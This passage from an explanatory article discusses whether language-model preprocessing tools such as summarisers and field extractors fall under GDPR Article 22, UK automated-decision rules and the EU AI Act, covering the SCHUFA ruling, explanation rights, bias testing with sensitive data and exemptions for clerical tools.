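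ZwillGen thinks a business in Colorado might be able to make a similar argument if someone reviews each output "alongside the relevant inputs" and uses independent judgement. For a preprocessing tool, the inputs are the original documents, so the reviewer would have to read them and the business would lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

### When a score is already a decision

Data protection law applies to all three tools, because even the parser processes personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process this data fairly and keep it accurate, and Mrs Smith could ask the council to correct a wrong mobility value. The stricter rules in Article 22 apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract,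 authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

If the points rule refuses home care without anyone looking at the case, Article 22 plainly applies, because the refusal is automated and serious. It doesn't matter that the last step is a simple rule. It is uncertain whether Article 22 applies when a caseworker signs the refusal after reading a summary or form.

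The leading judgment concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection, in which the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

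Applicants could make the same argument about an extracted field. A caseworker who sees only "mobility: some limitation" can't explain why the model didn't enter "severe". If the caseworker always follows the points total, the field has as much influence as the bank's credit score. It would be odd if the council could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve a result without seeing its basis.

On the other hand, SCHUFA's score predicted whether someone would repay a debt, while a summary describes existing evidence and doesn't point to a particular result. If every influential piece of information counted as a decision, Article 22 might cover a translated letter or a date copied from a passport, which would make the article unworkable. The court's ruling also concerned a probability value passed to another organisation, but a council usually controls its own pipeline, even if a vendor runs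 the software.

The argument for extending the ruling is therefore fairly strong for a severity field and weak for a summary that a caseworker reads alongside the file. It is harder to judge when an official relies on the summary alone. The best evidence would be about practice, such as how often officials open the original documents or depart from what the summary suggests. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on either kind of preprocessing.

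If Article 22 did apply, Mrs Smith would be entitled to meaningful information about how the system reached its result. In a 2025 case involving the Austrian branch of the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, the court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. To explain the points rule, the council could tell her that she would have received 8 points if the model had chosen "severe" instead of "some". It would also need to explain why the model chose "some", and rerunning her note with "Mr" in place of "Mrs" might help it do that.

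### The British rules

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets an organisation make significant decisions automatically if it has a lawful basis and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Reed's employer could therefore use the leadership field to decide automatically who gets an interview, provided it offered these safeguards and complied with discrimination law.

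The council has less freedom to automate its home-care rule because the mobility field is health information. Where a decision relies even partly on such data, full automation still requires either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract. In an employment pipeline, preprocessing can make the use of health information harder to notice. If a model turns a period of cancer treatment into "longest gap: 13 months", the rule receives only a number, although that number came from health information.

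In British law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. The same dispute about summaries could arise as in the EU, but British courts needn't follow the SCHUFA judgment, because it came after Brexit. A caseworker who approves Mrs Smith's total without reading her note has arguably checked only the addition. Their involvement in the decision would be much clearer if they read the note, compared it with the mobility field and could change the value.

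### Sensitive data for bias tests

Comparing outcomes by race, religion or disability requires data on those attributes, but the GDPR prohibits processing these "special categories" unless an exception applies. This protection against misuse of data can make it harder to discover that software is treating minorities badly. Estimating race from names doesn't avoid the problem, because an inference about someone's ethnicity can also be sensitive data. Sex and age aren't special categories, so organisations have more freedom to compare outcomes for men and women or for different age groups.

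The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act made it easier to test for bias. The Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use either kind. A council can therefore rely on it even if its summariser is exempt from the high-risk rules. The article is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so nobody has to wait until December 2027 to use it.

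The processing must be "strictly necessary", and the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), control access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. For systems that aren't high-risk, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

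These conditions favour swap tests on artificial documents, so an employer would struggle to justify collecting data on applicants' race just to see whether the model reacts to names. An employer or council has a much better case for using real people's data to answer questions a swap test can't, such as whether caseworkers describe disabled people's needs differently. Swapping "Mrs" for "Mr" in real care notes doesn't avoid the restrictions entirely, because the notes still contain health information. Artificial case notes like Rickman's are one way to avoid this problem, but they may omit the awkward details that cause errors.

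Another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, which could make independent audits difficult. A council that sends its records to a university or an outside auditor might breach this condition, even though an outsider would be more likely to report bad results frankly. The council could instead run the auditor's code on its own computers and share only totals. Totals are enough to calculate outcome rates, but an auditor investigating why the model left out a diagnosis usually needs to read the notes.

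Article 4a permits testing of systems that aren't high-risk but doesn't require it. Under the AI Act, a vendor that has exempted its summariser can therefore choose whether to test it for racial bias.

British law has long had an exception for monitoring equality. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to check whether groups are treated equally, subject to safeguards. They can't use this exception to make decisions about particular people. A council could use it to find out whether its model understates disabled applicants' needs, but would need another legal basis to use the same data to reopen an individual's case.

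### Whether clerical tools should be exempt

There are good reasons to regulate clerical tools lightly. Thousands of organisations convert PDFs, and a full risk assessment for each parser would be expensive and find little. Heavy rules could also keep worse methods in use. In the hospital study by Guevara and colleagues, the best models identified far more patients with adverse social circumstances than the existing diagnosis codes did. If a clinic abandoned extraction because of the paperwork, many patients who needed help with transport or housing might not get it. Discrimination law still applies when a tool is exempt from AI rules, and a person with time to read the original can correct a bad summary.

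But the exemptions are based on the assumption that work that looks clerical is unimportant, which is often wrong for language models. The Commission, for example, exempts tools that translate benefit applications because translation is "not decisive" for eligibility. That may be true of most letters, but translating "I cannot climb stairs" as "I find stairs tiring" could determine whether someone gets a ground-floor flat. The official and the applicant may both know too little of the other's language to notice the error.

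Making the exemption depend partly on evidence would be more sensible than treating every translator and summariser as high-risk. Before claiming it, a provider could run a swap test on a few hundred artificial cases, using both the tool and the customer's rule, and report how many outcomes changed beyond the noise floor. A parser would normally pass in an afternoon. A summariser that feeds a points rule would take longer, mainly because the provider would have to ask its customers how their rules use the text.
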